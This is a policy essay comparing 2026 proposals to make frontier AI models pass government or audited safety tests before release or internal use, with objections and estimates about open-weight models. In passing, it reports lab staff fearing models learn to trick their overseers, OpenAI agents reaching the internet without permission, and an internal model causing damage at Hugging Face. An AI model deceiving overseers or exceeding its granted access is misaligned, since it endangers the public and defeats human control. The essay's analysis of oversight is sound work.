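An early proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), came three weeks before the June executive order. The advocacy group (ARI) asked President Trump to make a successful review a condition of federal contracts. The rule would cover companies that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing for frontier training, and frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI prefers to target companies because a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date. Reviewers would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

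According to Cyprus Mail's summary of the plan, a company whose model failed would lose government business but could still sell the model to everyone else. The threat would have had little effect on Anthropic, because Trump had told agencies in February to stop using its models. ARI also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies for ignoring the rules.

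Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. He made the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, where he compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. Until June, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but Amodei argued that Mythos Preview had shown such laws to be insufficient. On 12 June, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's model without any of the testing he had described.

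In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei extended the idea to models that never go on sale. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that government agencies or organisations they license test every frontier model for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for loss of control. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". Amodei also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of only 14 days.

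In one of two proposals, OpenAI asked on 9 September for binding national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to a small group of well-resourced developers and that OpenAI did not endorse a particular federal bill.

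The second proposal came a few hours after Amodei's November essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To set the thresholds, OpenAI would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

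(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers perplexity hard to compare between companies and unable to capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for cyber risk, because GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many CyberGym tasks with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. A perplexity threshold could not distinguish the two settings, because both use the same underlying model.

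In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House on 23 July. Under the bill, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill does not require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model, and he wants that decision to be compulsory.

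| Plan | Who is covered | Who tests | What follows a failure | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May | Developers above the spending or revenue threshold | Federal reviewers, with CAISI's help | No federal contracts | Perhaps later, but incidents count at once |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frontier developers | Licensed private auditors | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict the model | Yes, an order can reach a model in development |
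| Sexton, August | Any company releasing a frontier model in the US | CAISI or licensed auditors | No release | Evaluation continues during development, but the decision concerns release |
| OpenAI, September | A few well-resourced developers | Independent assessors | A gate before release, with details left to Congress | Left open |
| Amodei, November | Frontier developers | Agencies or organisations they license | The government may block the model | Yes |
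| OpenAI, November | Developers that adopt the shared standards | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Yes, in principle |

The last column matters because an internal research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. On 24 November, Axios reported a widening gap between unreleased models' abilities and people's control over them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some laboratory employees fear their newest models are learning to trick their overseers.

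A power to block such a model helps only if officials know that something is wrong. ARI's proposal for reporting incidents, including near misses, may therefore be as useful as a test. About six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A duty to report this would have alerted people outside the company.

### Why the administration prefers voluntary measures

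The June order made test access voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News notes that Amodei's November plan goes further, with compulsory tests and risk assessments of models in internal use. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

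Trump's main reason is competition with China. According to InfoCom, he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, and has played down wider worries about AI. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

This argument is weaker against testing than against Amodei's waiting period. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company can keep training its next model while officials spend 30 days reviewing the current one, so a review delays sales more than research. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may assist with research directly slows development,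 and could use up between a sixth and a half of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would offset the lost time by blocking exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The administration also has a legal reason not to make testing compulsory. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued in May that it lacked the authority to do so, and recommended a voluntary scheme using the existing powers of CAISI and CISA. The export controls on Fable 5 do not refute this argument, because they did not require anyone to test a model. A general duty to test would probably need an act of Congress.

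Some of Trump's supporters disagree with him. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes a letter from Humans First in favour of compulsory tests and government approval before deployment. Compulsory testing has support well beyond Anthropic, although Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That may be true of his speed limits.

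### Laws already passed

The EU has the closest thing to a government power to test and block models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by having people attack them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch. The duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so they largely do not cover a research model that an American company keeps internal.

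American states have concentrated on audits. Illinois will require them from 2028. In September California passed SB 813, under which a state agency will write criteria for approving independent evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Diario TI notes that SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to hire an evaluator, and that AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to register until January 2029. If models' cyber abilities keep doubling every four months, the rate UK AISI estimated in April, they will double about three times between December 2026 and the start of the Illinois audits, and about six times before California's registration requirement starts.

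An audit can also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, an earlier California transparency law, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Because the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, he thinks a legal duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

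A federal law could also weaken the state laws by overriding them. Amodei opposes this and writes that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also thinks a company that obeys the new rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. OpenAI says it will support state laws until Congress acts.

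### The main objections

Some critics expect compulsory tests to protect the companies that are asking for them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that largely republishes other material, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and shut out everyone else. ARI and OpenAI would exempt small companies, which answers much of this objection. The objection is stronger for a challenger that has just reached ARI's threshold. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, it would equal 10% of a $100 million training budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. Free government testing and simple reports for new entrants would reduce the difference. The present arrangement also favors large developers, which have read a federal framework that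 smaller ones have not.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials in check. That is not quite fair. Amodei asked for a process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive" decisions, though he did not say how it should work. Sexton makes the same objection to the Fable 5 order, because the public could not tell whether the government had acted on evidence or out of hostility to Anthropic.

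ARI proposes that reviewers step aside while their agency is in a legal or contract dispute with the developer. That rule might have kept NSA staff from reviewing Anthropic's models, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order. The FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision with the commerce secretary, who signed that order, so private auditors provide less protection from politics than they might seem to.

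Published standards and reasons would help more. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration in August for a public framework and an unclassified account of how it decides to limit access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warns that unaccountable decisions will damage public trust. A law could require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals, which a voluntary scheme need not do. Without those safeguards, compulsory testing would give officials more power to keep acting on undisclosed grounds.

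Delay does harm even if officials decide fairly. Developers launch new models every few months, while Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. Defenders would go without the most useful models in the meantime, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.6. Sexton proposes letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first and putting time limits on any decision to block it. Early access would help a large bank more than a small software company left off the list of trusted defenders. A deadline after which the developer may release anyway would protect everyone from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through.

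The government has few testers. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, rather than $10 million, and wants it to be at least $100 million a year. The conservative America First Policy Institute also supports that figure, which is slightly more than UK AISI has and about 0.1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November. Cost is therefore a weak reason to reject compulsory tests, though finding experienced testers will take longer than finding the money.

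Licensed auditors could fill part of the gap sooner. In her paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu compares such an arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, in which outside assessors check and agencies decide. But the research centres she proposes would not depend on developers for money, while the auditors in the FRONTIER Act would work for the companies they check. The accidents in Irregular's tests are another reason not to rely on one popular auditor. Government testers would still need to repeat some of the auditors' work.

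### What a 30-day review can achieve against open-weight models

A law that delays American models does little good if attackers can soon download an equivalent elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by about four months. UK AISI estimated in July that the gap for cyber tasks was four to seven months.

Suppose a closed model is ready on day 0 and an open-weight model matches it four to seven months later, or about day 120 to day 210. If the government tests the closed model for 30 days before defenders get access, defenders have a head start of 90 to 180 days. If they get access on day 0, while the government is still testing, they have 120 to 210 days. Testing first therefore shortens their head start by between a seventh and a quarter. This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the model from attackers throughout, or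 that its safeguards hold. It also assumes that open-weight developers make progress independently. If they distill closed models after release, a delay would slow them too.

Open-source maintainers could repair only a small share of the reported flaws in that time. Between 22 May and 2 November, they patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 97 every 30 days. At that rate, they would patch fewer than 600 in 180 days and would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still without a patch in November, even if no new ones arrived. A private head start therefore helps companies that own their code much more than open-source projects, unless it comes with people or money to write repairs.

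The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 finished UK AISI's simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview, but was much weaker at building exploits. So a delay may keep the ability to build difficult exploits scarce for longer than the average lag suggests.

A 30-day review can find faults in a closed model's safeguards before millions of people can use the model, but it can't permanently keep attackers from getting the same cyber capabilities. Finding those faults is worthwhile even if an open-weight equivalent arrives later, because an attacker with a working jailbreak would otherwise have those capabilities months earlier.

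Tests before release are even more important for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. An American law could require American developers to have such models tested first, but it would have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its model at home. ARI's threat to withhold federal contracts would have no effect on that developer if it had never sought one. Amodei again proposes restricting China's access to chips, which might lengthen the lag but would not affect models already in circulation.

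### Congress in early December

As of early December 2026, no federal law required tests of frontier models. OpenAI had asked Congress to act before it adjourned that month. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill and would lapse if the outgoing Congress did not pass it by early January. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that lawmakers were negotiating to add three other bills, which Amodei and OpenAI support, to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. The three bills would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but would not require anyone to test a model.

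Other lawmakers want to go much further than testing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams. Some safety researchers also consider Amodei's plan too weak. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

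Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans might now cooperate on safety legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto any bill that passed. Supporters would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.
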